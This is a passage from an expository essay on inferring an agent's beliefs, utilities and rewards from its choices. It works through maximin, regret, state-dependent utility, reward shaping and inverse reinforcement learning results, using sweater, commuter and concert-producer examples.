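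An observer can learn more from an agent that pursues many goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) uses an agent's policy and goals to identify its model of the environment, whereas inverse reinforcement learning uses the policy and the model to identify the goal. Its theorem covers agents that observe the full state of their environment and perform well enough on a large set of simple goals, such as bringing about a particular state. The better the agent performs, or the more complex the goals it can achieve, the more accurate its model has to be. These recovered beliefs are about what actions do, while B(l) is about which world is actual. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

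### Testing the beliefs on choices left out

Matching a single choice is weak evidence for the ascribed beliefs. If each of two actions is better than the other in some possible world, the observer can match either choice by ascribing a suitable belief. A stronger test is to set some choices aside, ascribe beliefs based on the rest, and see whether those beliefs predict the choices left out.

The raincoat provides such a test. Suppose that the original utilities still hold and that cycling with a coat is worth 3.6 on a dry day and 1.8 on a wet one. The observer infers from the decision to cycle that rain is implausible, and predicts that the commuter will leave the coat at home, since cycling without it on a dry day is worth 4. If the commuter packs it, no belief about the weather can make the maximin model fit that choice. Under maximin, cycling without a coat is best if only dry weather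 is plausible, and the bus is best otherwise. Expected utility matches the choice if the probability of rain is between 1/3 and 4/7. A higher utility for cycling in the rain could also explain the choice, so the failed prediction shows that the model is wrong but doesn't identify which part is at fault.

The choices left out should come from local states that the observer did not use for fitting. Otherwise, a record of past actions would predict them just as well. The predictions should also depend on the beliefs. If one action is best in every possible world, a correct prediction supports the ascribed utilities but is no evidence of what the agent considers plausible.

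Many ordinary tasks offer few choices that reveal an agent's beliefs. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy in inferring agents' motivations from their behaviour in a navigation task, but less than 50% accuracy for their belief systems. Agents in this task could behave neutrally for as long as they liked, without revealing what they believed. The paper suggests asking agents to explain their decisions or respond to hypothetical cases, and placing them in competition or negotiation, where neutral behaviour may be harder to sustain. An observer who can set up the agent's situation can also design choices like the one about the raincoat, which the commuter would pack given one belief and leave at home given another.

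## Why different models match the same choices

Many models match the sweater policy, including the earlier maximin model. Under this policy, the agent wears the sweater if it knows the weather is cold, or knows only that the weather is cold or OK, and otherwise goes without. An observer can change the decision criterion, the beliefs or the utilities and still match all seven choices, as long as another part of the model changes to compensate.

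### Criterion against utility

An agent that uses *minmax regret* picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the utility lost by not taking the best action for the actual state. Suppose wearing the sweater is worth 2 in cold weather and 0 in OK or hot weather, while going without is worth 0 in cold weather, 1 in OK weather and 3 in hot weather. Going without then brings a regret of 2 in cold weather, while wearing the sweater brings a regret of 1 in OK weather and 3 in hot weather. If the weather could be cold or OK, the largest regret is 1 for wearing the sweater and 2 for going without, so the agent wears it. If hot weather is possible, the largest regret is 3 for wearing it and at most 2 for going without, so the agent goes without.

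Maximin does not match the choices with these numbers, because both actions have a worst result of 0 at "cold or OK". But the earlier maximin utilities (3, 2 and 0 for wearing, 1, 3 and 3 for going without) also work for minmax regret. The right action has a utility of 3 in every state, so each regret is 3 minus the utility, and the action with the higher worst utility has the lower worst regret.

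The *competitive ratio* is a third criterion, which computer scientists use to judge algorithms that must act before they have all their input. For each action, the agent divides the best utility in each state by the action's utility there, then picks the action whose largest ratio is smallest. Replacing each utility u in the regret model by 2ᵘ turns differences into ratios. Wearing the sweater then has utilities of 4, 1 and 1, and going without has utilities of 1, 2 and 8. The three mistakes have ratios of 4, 2 and 8, which rank in the same order as their regrets, so the choices are the same.

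Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the three criteria fit exactly the same policies. An observer can turn a maximin model into a regret model by raising the utility of the best action in each state to a common top value. This does not change how maximin ranks any two actions, because the lower of their two worst results always comes from a state in which the other action does better, so that result is never raised. Regret is then the top value minus the utility, as in the sweater example.

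This argument requires that the agent is never indifferent between actions. Brafman and Tennenholtz extend the equivalence to agents that can be indifferent, but it can fail in that case. Suppose wearing a sweater and going without are both worth 0 in a blizzard, while on an OK day going without is worth 2 and wearing it is worth 1. When both kinds of weather are possible, a maximin agent is indifferent, because both actions have a worst result of 0. A regret model cannot reproduce this pattern. Neither action brings regret in the blizzard, and only wearing the sweater brings regret on the OK day, so an agent that minimizes regret must prefer to go without. A competitive ratio model fails for the same reason.

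Even *maximax*, which picks the action with the best possible result, fits the sweater policy with the same utilities used for regret. At "cold or OK", wearing the sweater could yield 2 and going without at most 1. Whenever hot weather is possible, going without could yield 3. So an observer cannot tell from these seven choices whether the agent is extremely cautious or extremely optimistic.

For two actions and no indifference, maximax always fits the same policies as maximin. With three or more it can fit others, because, as Brafman and Tennenholtz note, the condition on chains then has to compare the best results instead of the worst. The earlier rankings of skiing, jogging and walking, which no maximin model can match, show the difference. Maximax matches all of them with these utilities:

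| | Snow | Rain | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ski | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Jog | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Walk | 2 | 7 | 4 |

The criteria are interchangeable only while the observer is free to choose the utilities. With fixed utilities, they can disagree completely. In an example from Brafman and Tennenholtz, each of four actions is the choice of a different criterion:

| Utility in state 1 | Utility in state 2 | Criterion that picks this action |
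|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | Minmax regret |
| 40 | 20 | Competitive ratio |
| 30 | 21 | Maximin |
| 70 | 1 | Maximax |

### Worst cases against sums

An agent that adds up advantages can follow the sweater policy too. For this agent, wearing the sweater is better than going without by 2 in cold weather, but worse by 1 in OK weather and by 4 in hot weather. The agent adds the numbers for each kind of weather that is still possible and wears the sweater if the total is positive. The total is +1 for "cold or OK", −2 for "cold or hot", −5 for "OK or hot" and −3 if all three are possible.

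Such weights exist for every two-action policy that maximin can match without ties. To construct them, we rank the states by how bad the mistake in each one is and assign weights of 1, 2, 4, and so on, starting with the least bad. A state's weight is positive if the first action is right there and negative if the second is. Each weight is larger in size than all the smaller ones together, so the worst mistake still possible determines the sign of the sum, just as it determines the maximin choice. The order of two equally bad mistakes doesn't matter, because the same action must be right in both states. Otherwise the agent would be indifferent when only those two states were possible.

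A similar method works for any number of actions. With n states, the observer can replace each whole-number maximin utility u with −(n + 1)⁻ᵘ. One result at a given level then lowers the total more than n results at the next level up, so adding up the new utilities preserves maximin's strict rankings. This replaces a very cautious criterion with an ordinary one and a steeply curved utility function. The reverse is not always possible, as Alex's choices among chocolate bars showed. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) later proved a more general theorem about how a change in the decision rule ascribed to an agent can be offset by a change in the preferences ascribed to it.

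The criterion also determines which features of the utilities an observer can infer from the choices. Under maximin only their order matters, so the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 could become −100, 1, 2 and 50 without changing the agent's choices. But adding 10 to the utilities of both actions in the cold would change them, because the worst result at "cold or OK" would then never occur in the cold, and the agent would go without the sweater. The same addition changes nothing in the regret model or the sum, where only the difference between the two actions' utilities in each state matters.

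### Probability against utility

In an expected-utility model, each weight in the sum is a probability multiplied by a difference in utility. The choices depend only on the products, so different factors can produce the same policy:

| | Cold | OK | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in favour of wearing | +2 | −1 | −4 |
| First model: probability | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| First model: utility gap | +6 | −3 | −12 |
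| Second model: probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Second model: utility gap | +4 | −4 | −16 |

The observer can choose any probabilities above zero and divide the weights by them to get the utility gaps. The wearer could even be 98% sure of cold weather, with gaps of about +2.04, −100 and −400. These models still match the same choices after the wearer learns that one kind of weather is impossible, because this multiplies each model's remaining probabilities by a common factor, which affects both actions equally.

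Savage's theorem seems to avoid the problem, because it gives a unique set of probabilities. It assigns utilities to outcomes, such as winning £10, that can occur in any state. Suppose an observer offers the wearer three tickets. One pays £10 if the weather is cold, another if it is OK, and the third if it is hot. If the wearer values the tickets equally, and £10 is worth the same in all weathers, each kind of weather must have a probability of 1/3.

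But the second model also fits these bets if money is worth only half as much to the wearer in the cold as in other weather. In that model the cold is twice as likely as each alternative, so the two differences cancel. This is consistent with Savage's conditions, which require the wearer to rank outcomes in the same order in every state but allow the size of the benefit to vary. More money is still better in every kind of weather.

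Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls state-independent utility a tacit convention that the axioms do not imply. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, adds that no choice in Savage's framework could refute it. An observer can multiply the probability of each state by any positive number, divide the utility of every outcome in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so they add up to 1. The ranking of acts stays the same. An observer who treats Savage's unique probabilities as a person's actual beliefs therefore relies on an assumption that the choices cannot support.

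Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane illustrated the problem with currencies in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990). *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) gives a simple version with two currencies, here called pounds and francs. A franc is worth £1 if some event happens and £2 if it does not. Someone who is indifferent between winning £1 if the event happens and £1 if it does not seems to give the event a probability of 1/2. But the same person is indifferent between 2 francs if it happens and 1 franc if it does not, since each prize is worth £2 when it is paid. An observer who assumes that a franc always has the same utility will conclude that the probability is 1/3. At most one of the two currencies can have constant utility, and the bets do not show which.

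### What more would identify the beliefs

One remedy is to ask about lotteries that specify the probability of each state. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) adds a second preference relation, over lotteries on combinations of a state and a prize, and links it to the person's preferences among ordinary acts. For example, the wearer could be asked to compare two lotteries, each decided by a coin toss. One gives either cold weather with £10 or hot weather with nothing, and the other gives either cold weather with nothing or hot weather with £10. The wearer is indifferent between them on the first model, but on the second prefers the lottery that pays in hot weather. Beliefs about the weather cannot explain this preference, because the coin fixes the chances. Once the observer has measured how the value of money varies with the weather, the observer can infer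 the wearer's probabilities from ordinary bets.

Not every extra preference of this kind is enough to determine a person's probabilities. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* compares two sets of axioms. One relies on an arbitrary auxiliary probability, so it leaves the person's own probabilities undetermined. The other makes them unique, but they can differ from those that a classic theorem similar to Savage's would ascribe, even when the person's preferences look the same in every state. The drawback is that nobody can actually choose a lottery over the weather, so the observer has to rely on answers to hypothetical questions.

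Karni's 2008 theory uses choices that a person could make, but requires the person to have some influence over what happens. For example, someone might receive a cholesterol test result, choose how much to exercise and buy health insurance. Karni looks for a *constant utility bet*, here an insurance policy whose payments exactly offset the direct effect of each state of health on the person's utility. A person with such a policy would have no reason to exercise more after a bad result, because becoming ill would no longer lower their total utility. The observer can therefore identify the policy from the person's behaviour and use it as a reference point for measuring probabilities.

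Baccelli disputes that influence over events is necessary. Suppose the agent's behaviour calls for a different probability distribution pⱼ for different acts. An observer who wants to replace these with other distributions must divide the probability of each state s by some weight w(s), and use the same weights for every act, if the value of an outcome may depend on the state but not also on the act. The new probabilities must still add up to 1:

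Σₛ pⱼ(s) / w(s) = 1 for every j.

If there are three states and three linearly independent distributions (none is a weighted combination of the others), the only solution is w(s) = 1 for every state, so no alternative probabilities are available. The distributions (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), (5/8, 1/8, 1/4) and (3/10, 1/10, 3/5) are linearly independent. If the second and third were instead (1/8, 1/2, 3/8) and (1/12, 2/3, 1/4), the second would be the average of the other two, and weights of 1/2, 1 and 3/2 would give a second valid set of probabilities.

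An agent can use different probabilities to evaluate different acts even if its acts don't influence events. For example, in *maxmin expected utility*, the agent considers several probability distributions and judges each act by the one that gives it the lowest expected utility. Baccelli concludes that choices can identify the beliefs of some agents with imprecise beliefs, but not those of an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. This conclusion depends on the assumption about the weights, which Baccelli calls restrictive. It is also hard to say whether the resulting set of distributions describes only what the agent believes or also how much it dislikes uncertainty.

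Utilities can depend on more than the state and the outcome. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) considers decision makers who also care about what would have happened if they had decided differently, such as a doctor who minds a patient's death more if another treatment would have prevented it. If beliefs and utilities are both subjective, choices can't separate them here either. If the decision maker ranks lotteries over combinations of actual and hypothetical outcomes, the rankings determine the utilities up to their zero point and unit. But if the uncertainty is about which type of individual the decision concerns, even a complete record of preferences leaves an unknown constant in the utilities for each type, just as an observer can add 10 to both sweater utilities in the cold.

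### Plausibility against utility

A similar trade-off exists for agents without probabilities. Suppose the right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0 in every kind of weather, so no mistake is worse than another. Suppose also that the wearer considers hot weather most plausible, cold weather next and OK weather least, and applies maximin only to the most plausible weather it has not ruled out. This wearer follows the sweater policy exactly. It goes without the sweater whenever the weather might be hot, wears it when the weather might be cold but not hot, and goes without it when it knows the weather is OK. It avoids overheating because hot weather seems most plausible, whereas the wearer in the original model does so because overheating is the worst result.

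When the utilities are free, an observer can always replace such a ranking by raising the utilities in the less plausible states. Brafman and Tennenholtz do this by adding m × n to every utility in a state of rank m, where n is the highest utility. Here n is 1, and hot, cold and OK weather have ranks 1, 2 and 3:

| | Cold | OK | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear the sweater | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Go without | 2 | 4 | 2 |

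Plain maximin with these utilities makes the same seven choices. Brafman and Tennenholtz see an advantage in letting one utility function represent both how desirable a result is and how likely the state is. But because the function combines the two, an observer can't tell from these choices alone what the agent believes.

A bet can separate the two explanations if the prize has the same utility in all weathers. Suppose the wearer, who does not know the weather, can choose between £10 if it is hot and £10 if it is cold. A plain maximin agent is indifferent, because it could win nothing either way. An agent that considers hot weather most plausible prefers the bet on hot weather. This test works only because the observer has assumed how the prize's utility varies with the weather, as Savage also had to.

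### Reward against reward

When an agent makes a series of choices, an observer often divides its utility into a reward for each step. Many different divisions produce the same behaviour. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell identified a family of changes that never affects which policies are best. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. For every move from state s to state s′, add to the reward

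F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies rewards for each step of delay. Over a whole course of events s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the total discounted addition is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This number depends only on the starting state, so every plan from that state gains or loses the same amount.

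For example, suppose the wearer knows that it is cold and has the sweater in a drawer. Putting it on has a reward of −1 for the effort, taking it off again 0, going out in it 3 and going out without it 1. If γ is 0.9, putting it on and then going out is worth −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, which is better than 1. Now give the state of wearing the sweater indoors a potential of 10 and the other states 0:

| Move | Original reward | Addition | New reward |
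|---|---|---|---|
| Put the sweater on | −1 | +9 | 8 |
| Take it off | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Go out wearing it | 3 | −10 | −7 |
| Go out without it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The new rewards describe someone who loves putting on sweaters and hates going out in them. But putting one on and going out is still worth 8 − 0.9 × 7 = 1.7, and going out without one is still worth 1. The deductions are necessary because, if the observer added only the bonus of 9, the best plan would be to keep putting the sweater on and taking it off forever.

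Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If an added reward depends on the move but does not have this form, then for some environment and some original reward, the agent's best behaviour with the addition is not best under the original reward. So only potential-based additions are safe for every environment and original reward.

In a particular environment, more rewards can be equivalent, and how many depends on what the observer sees. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues classified these ambiguities in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). If the observer sees only which actions are optimal in each state, they can't detect any change to the reward that preserves the set of optimal actions. For instance, the reward for going out in the sweater could be 4 instead of 3, since putting it on would still be best.

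An agent that sometimes chooses worse actions can reveal more about its rewards. Suppose it chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of that action's value. With the original rewards, it puts the sweater on about 67% of the time, because the values are 1.7 and 1. With a reward of 4, the first value rises to 2.6 and the frequency to 83%. Skalse and colleagues show that an observer who knows how noisy the agent's choices are still can't detect two kinds of change to the rewards. One is adding a potential, which shifts the values of all actions in a state equally. The other is redistributing reward among the possible next states without changing the average. For example, if the sun comes out half the time, going out in the sweater could be worth 3 in either weather, or 6 under cloud and 0 in sunshine.

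Noise in choices helps identify beliefs for a similar reason. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) analyses experiments in which people chose which of two cages, A or B, they considered more probable. If someone always chooses the cage they consider more probable, an observer learns only whether their probability for A is above or below 1/2, so a continuum of beliefs that violate Bayes' rule fits the choices of a perfect Bayesian. If the choices are noisy in the way the statistical model assumes, their frequencies identify the beliefs, although in practice very noisy choices can still make it hard to tell a Bayesian from someone with other beliefs. This method also depends on the assumed form of the noise, because the observer uses it to infer how strongly the person favours one cage.

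### When the difference changes predictions

Ambiguity between models doesn't affect predictions if the models agree on every choice the agent will face. The two probability models of the sweater policy agree on the original seven choices, and they still agree after any new evidence, as long as both assign that evidence the same likelihood in each kind of weather. Bayes' rule then multiplies the probability of each kind of weather by the same number in both models, so the products of probability and utility still match.

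The two models disagree if someone gives the wearer the probabilities directly. Suppose a forecast that the wearer trusts completely gives a 40% chance of cold weather and a 60% chance of OK weather. On the first model, wearing the sweater is better by 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.6. On the second, it is worse by 0.8, because 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 4 = −0.8. The forecast replaces the beliefs in both models, so differences in belief no longer cancel the difference in utilities.

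Adding an option can make the decision criteria lead to different choices. Suppose the wearer could also go out in swimwear, which in the regret model is worth −10 in the cold and 5 in OK weather. The wearer would not choose it at "cold or OK", but its high value in OK weather raises the regret for the other two actions. The largest regret is now 5 for wearing the sweater and 4 for going without, so the wearer leaves the sweater at home. In the original maximin model, the ranking of those two actions does not depend on what else is available, so the wearer still puts the sweater on.

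Adding a potential preserves the agent's choices when the environment changes, but not always when the discount factor does. The added terms cancel whatever the environment does, so the original and altered rewards still lead to the same choices if the sun starts to come out more often. The redistributed reward can then lead to a different choice, because if the sun comes out 90% of the time, going out in the sweater is worth only 0.6 on average to the agent that gains 6 under cloud, and that agent doesn't put it on. If the discount factor γ falls to 0.5, even the original and altered rewards can disagree. The original rewards make putting the sweater on worth 0.5, less than the 1 for going out without it, while the altered rewards make putting it on worth 4.5.

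Mistaking probabilities for utilities can be harmful when an agent's actions affect which states are possible. Grant and Karni (2002), in *Why Does it Matter that Beliefs and Valuations be Correctly Represented?*, give the example of a concert producer who hires an advertising agent. Demand may be high, moderate or low, with revenues of $200, $100 and $30. The agent can run a narrow campaign, which leaves all three levels of demand possible, or a wide one, which rules out low demand but takes more effort. The effort lowers the agent's utility by 1 unit for the narrow campaign and 3 for the wide one.

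The agent considers the three levels equally likely but envies the producer, so money is worth more to him when the producer earns less. The utility of pay is its square root multiplied by 1 at high demand, 1.5 at moderate demand and 2.5 at low demand. From the agent's bets, the producer ascribes to him a constant utility for money and probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. For a given campaign, this model ranks every pay scheme correctly. The producer uses it to design a contract that pays $16 if demand is high or moderate and nothing if it is low:

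| | Wide campaign | Narrow campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's utility according to the producer | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Agent's actual utility | 5 − 3 = 2 | 3.33 − 1 = 2.33 |

The producer expects the agent to accept the tie and run the wide campaign, which would leave the producer $134 on average. The agent instead runs the narrow one, which leaves the producer about $99. When the wearer learned something about the weather, the probabilities changed by the same factor for both actions. Here the campaign determines which states are possible, so the factor differs between the actions and no longer cancels.

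Even correct probabilities may not be enough. In Grant and Karni's second case, envy adds 0, 1 and 2 units to the agent's utility at high, moderate and low demand respectively, whatever he is paid. These additions don't affect his bets, and the producer correctly infers that the three levels are equally likely. The producer offers the agent $36 unless demand is low, expecting both campaigns to be worth 3 to him, but the wide one is worth 3.5 and the narrow one 4. They differ because only the narrow campaign leaves him a chance of seeing the producer do badly.

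## Choosing among the models that match

The concert producer relied on one of two models that ranked every pay scheme for a given campaign identically, and earned less than expected. An observer in that position can apply a general rule (such as preferring the simpler model), restrict the search to a narrow class of models, or collect choices on which the models disagree. Applying a general rule takes the least effort but is the least likely to settle which model is right.

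### The least committed belief

When the goals and the criterion are known, Brafman and Tennenholtz prefer the most general belief assignment that matches. If the maximin commuter takes the bus instead of cycling, this rule ascribes the belief that both wet and dry weather are plausible, although a belief in wet weather alone would also match. The rule is a reasonable default because a later choice can overturn the belief it ascribes. For example, the commuter may one day be able to work at home, which is worth 0 if the day is dry and 5 if it is wet, while the bus is worth 2 if dry and 3 if wet. The bus is still best if both kinds of weather are plausible, but staying at home is best if only wet weather is, so a commuter who stays at home shows that the default belief was too broad.

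Under maximin, the rule yields exactly one belief at a local state whenever any belief matches. For a series of choices, it also needs the assumptions behind Brafman and Tennenholtz's algorithm, such as admissible belief change and perfect recall. The rule doesn't work if the observer can also choose the utilities, because giving every outcome the same utility matches any behaviour, even when every possible world is plausible. The most general model is then one in which the agent has no preferences among outcomes.

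The observer also cannot choose the criterion by asking which one makes the agent look sensible. Brafman and Tennenholtz discuss an example in which one action yields 1 in each of 100 states, while another yields 1,000 in 99 of them and 0 in the last. A maximin agent picks the first, which seems absurd if the numbers are dollars. But if they are utilities ascribed to a maximin agent, only their order is meaningful, and the agent merely ranks the 0 below everything else. The observer needs a measure of the outcomes from outside the model, such as money, to treat the choice as evidence against maximin.

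### Why simplicity does not pick out the sensible model

McCarthy advised preferring the smaller of two sets of beliefs that explain the behaviour equally well. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examine how much such advice helps when the agent may be irrational. They divide a model into a reward function and a *planner*, whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. A planner-reward pair matches if the planner, given the reward, produces the agent's policy. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy and the environment, so watching the agent for longer would not help.

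Any reward function can then belong to a matching pair, because some planner ignores its input and always produces the observed policy. Three pairs are especially easy to construct:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The agent wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action the agent takes, 0 for others | The agent wants to do exactly what it does |
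| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action the agent takes, 0 for others | The agent always does what it most dislikes |

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. To test whether simplicity excludes them, they measure a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Running a matching pair's planner on its reward produces the policy, so no matching pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a program that generates the policy needs only a few extra instructions to generate any one of the degenerate pairs, so these pairs are close to the minimum complexity.

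Being compact gives a sensible model little advantage over a degenerate one. The 40 utilities that replaced a table of over a million rows also give a short description of the robot's policy. A degenerate planner can contain the same 40 numbers and use them to compute each action, and pairing it with a reward of 0 gives a model only a few instructions longer than the sensible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, for people, the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones because it has to specify how far each choice departs from what the person wants. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full model would have to include the size of this effect for each person and product, and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what counts as a mistake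 also vary between cultures, and even within one person. The policy does not determine any of this, so the model must contain additional information. This part of the argument is a conjecture, because nobody has a sensible pair to measure.

A simpler argument shows that we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. If we reverse every reward and have the planner reverse them back before using them, the behaviour stays the same, and the new planner and rewards together are only a few instructions longer.

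A helper who acts on the wrong reward can do very badly. Let D be the largest possible difference in value between two policies under any allowed reward, and let R be a reward that produces it. If the helper's policy has value v under R, its shortfall is the best value minus v. Under the reversed reward, the worst policy becomes the best, and the shortfall is v minus the worst value. The two shortfalls add up to D, so at least one is D/2 or more. A helper who cannot rule out either reward therefore risks at least half of the greatest possible loss, whatever policy they choose.

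### Attempts to rescue simplicity

The result depends on the programming language. In a contrived language, the sensible pair could be named "0" and every other pair could have a very long name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the argument to languages that can express operations such as "reverse the reward" briefly. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, but an observer who designed a language to favour the sensible pair would already have to know which pair that was.

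Counting running time as well as length doesn't help. The planner that ignores its reward takes no longer than the policy. The greedy planner, in the second row of the table, can also run the policy just once if it receives the reward as a program, because it can detect that the program merely wraps the policy. Otherwise it is slower, because it has to run the policy once for each available action.

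Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but a combination that uses one of them in some states and another in the rest can still meet the requirement. The reversed version of the sensible pair meets it even more easily, because reversal adds almost no complexity to either part.

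Looking inside the agent can distinguish some pairs of models that match the same choices. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a full house at poker and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing confidently. She may want his money, in which case her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, in which case her algorithm estimates that chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Reading the algorithm would show which explanation is right, but only if a variable named "chance of winning" represents that. Watching Alice when she knows Bob's hand would also seem to settle it, but only for an observer who assumes that she then acts sensibly on what she wants.

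Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*. These assumptions concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and they cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some normative assumptions, because people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes. McCarthy's requirement that a machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals is a normative assumption, and it excludes the agent that always does what it most dislikes.

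The assumption used to choose among matching pairs can determine whether a system counts as overriding someone's preferences. Suppose an advertising system gets people to buy a product. One matching pair describes rational buyers who want the product, and another describes buyers who still don't want it but whom the system has pushed into buying it. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding someone's preferences as putting them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret, as measured by the ascribed reward. By that definition, the system has overridden the buyers' preferences only under the second pair.

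### A class of models small enough to identify

An observer who assumes a specific form for the model can identify beliefs and preferences together from choices. *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences* (Ficici and Pfeffer, 2008) does this for a negotiation game. Each player has coloured chips and needs particular colours to move across a board towards a goal. A player earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 25 for each square short of it, and earns 10 for each unused chip. A *proposer* offers an exchange of chips to a *responder*, who can accept it, accept another player's offer, or refuse both. The proposer does not see that other player's chips.

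A proposer may make a generous offer because it likes being generous or because it thinks the responder would refuse anything less. In the model, the proposer's utility for an offer is a weighted sum of the points each side would gain. The proposer believes that the responder also uses a weighted sum, with different weights, and that the rival offer has some utility z. An offer's expected utility is the proposer's utility for it multiplied by the proposer's estimate of the chance that the responder will accept. The proposer picks offers with higher expected utility more often, according to a fixed formula.

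To see why the parts are identifiable, suppose an offer has a single benefit x, which has weight w for the proposer and believed weight v for the responder. The expected utility is then

EU(x) = wx / (1 + (1 + eᶻ)e⁻ᵛˣ).

If v is positive, acceptance becomes almost certain as x grows, and the expression approaches the straight line wx, whose slope gives w. Dividing the expression by wx then gives the believed chance of acceptance at every x. How fast that chance rises gives v, and its level gives z. The proposer can always offer to exchange nothing, which has expected utility 0, so the expected utilities of the other offers can be calculated from their frequencies.

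The proof has limits that matter in practice. It covers each type of proposer separately, so different mixtures of types might still produce the same behaviour. It also assumes that benefits can be arbitrarily large, whereas the chips in a real game limit what anyone can offer. Finally, the proof holds only if v differs from 0. When v = 0, the proposer thinks the responder is indifferent to the offer's benefits and expects every offer to have the same chance of acceptance, 1/(2 + eᶻ), so w = 3 with z = 0 produces the same choices as w = 4 with z ≈ 0.69.

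Ficici and Pfeffer fitted several versions of the model to 536 proposals by 69 people, who earned a cent for each point. The table converts their average log-likelihoods into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each version gave to the offer a person actually made, in games that the fitting had not used:

| What the model assumes about the proposer | Typical probability of the actual offer |
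|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 0.67% |
| Thinks the responder has the proposer's own preferences | 1.11% |
| Has no beliefs about the responder | 1.20% |
| Has correct beliefs about responders | 1.68% |
| Has beliefs that all proposers share | 1.69% |
| Has beliefs that may be wrong and differ between proposers | 1.71% |

The improvement from 1.20% to 1.68% is good evidence that proposers took responders' preferences into account. They evidently did not assume responders were like themselves, since the model with that assumption did worse than one with no beliefs.

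Ficici and Pfeffer also conclude that the proposers' beliefs were slightly wrong, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The improvement over the model with correct beliefs has a one-sided p-value of 0.07, and the model with correct beliefs better predicted how much an offer would benefit the responder, with a similar p-value. In a representative fit, about two-thirds of responders cared mainly about their own gain. About 74% of proposers expected only half of responders to be like this, and the rest expected 97%. The fitting procedure started from the responders' true weights, which may partly explain any beliefs that stayed close to those weights.

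The model also omits risk aversion. Ficici and Pfeffer note that a proposer might make a generous offer just to avoid uncertainty about acceptance. In their model, only generosity or pessimism about the responder can explain such an offer, even though the model's parameters are identifiable.

### Varying the task

An observer who can change the agent's circumstances can narrow down the rewards without assuming such a specific formula for them. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh distinguish ambiguity that remains in every environment (representational unidentifiability) from ambiguity that better experiments can remove (experimental unidentifiability). Adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, never changes the best behaviour, so this ambiguity always remains. They show that the observer can remove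 the rest by choosing the right environments, and that in one of their settings a small number of environments is enough.

For example, suppose someone likes going out in a sweater best and staying in least. The observer is free to choose the zero and unit of the reward scale, and does so by setting these rewards to 1 and 0. Suppose the reward for going out without a sweater is 0.7. To find it, the observer offers a choice between going out without a sweater and a gamble that gives the sweater outing with probability p and otherwise an evening in. At p = 0.5 the person declines the gamble, so the reward is above 0.5. At p = 0.75 the person accepts, so it is below 0.75. Each choice halves the range, and ten choices narrow it to about 0.001.

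A single environment often doesn't provide enough information to identify an agent's reward. Amin, Jiang and Singh point out in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that this can be true even when a person actively helps the learner.

Varying how much the future counts can separate rewards that differ by a potential. Suppose the wearer chooses by the same noisy exponential rule as before and always goes out once the sweater is on. Let a be the reward for putting the sweater on, c for then going out in it, and b for going out without it. If the wearer puts the sweater on 67% of the time at a discount factor of 0.9, then a + 0.9c − b = 0.7. If the frequency falls to 38% at a discount factor of 0.5, then a + 0.5c − b = −0.5. Subtracting gives 0.4c = 1.2, so c is 3 and a − b is −2. With the altered rewards from the earlier example, 8 for putting the sweater on and −7 for going out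 in it, the frequency would have risen to 97% at a discount factor of 0.5.

An experimenter can seldom change how patient an agent is, but making the task more likely to end early has the same effect as making the agent less patient, provided that the agent knows the new odds.

All these methods assume something about how the agent chooses. An agent that always picks the worst option, and has rewards of −1, −0.7 and 0 for the three evenings, would accept and decline the same gambles as the person above. This holds at every p, so further tasks could not distinguish the two. Amin and Singh avoid the problem by assuming that the agent behaves optimally.

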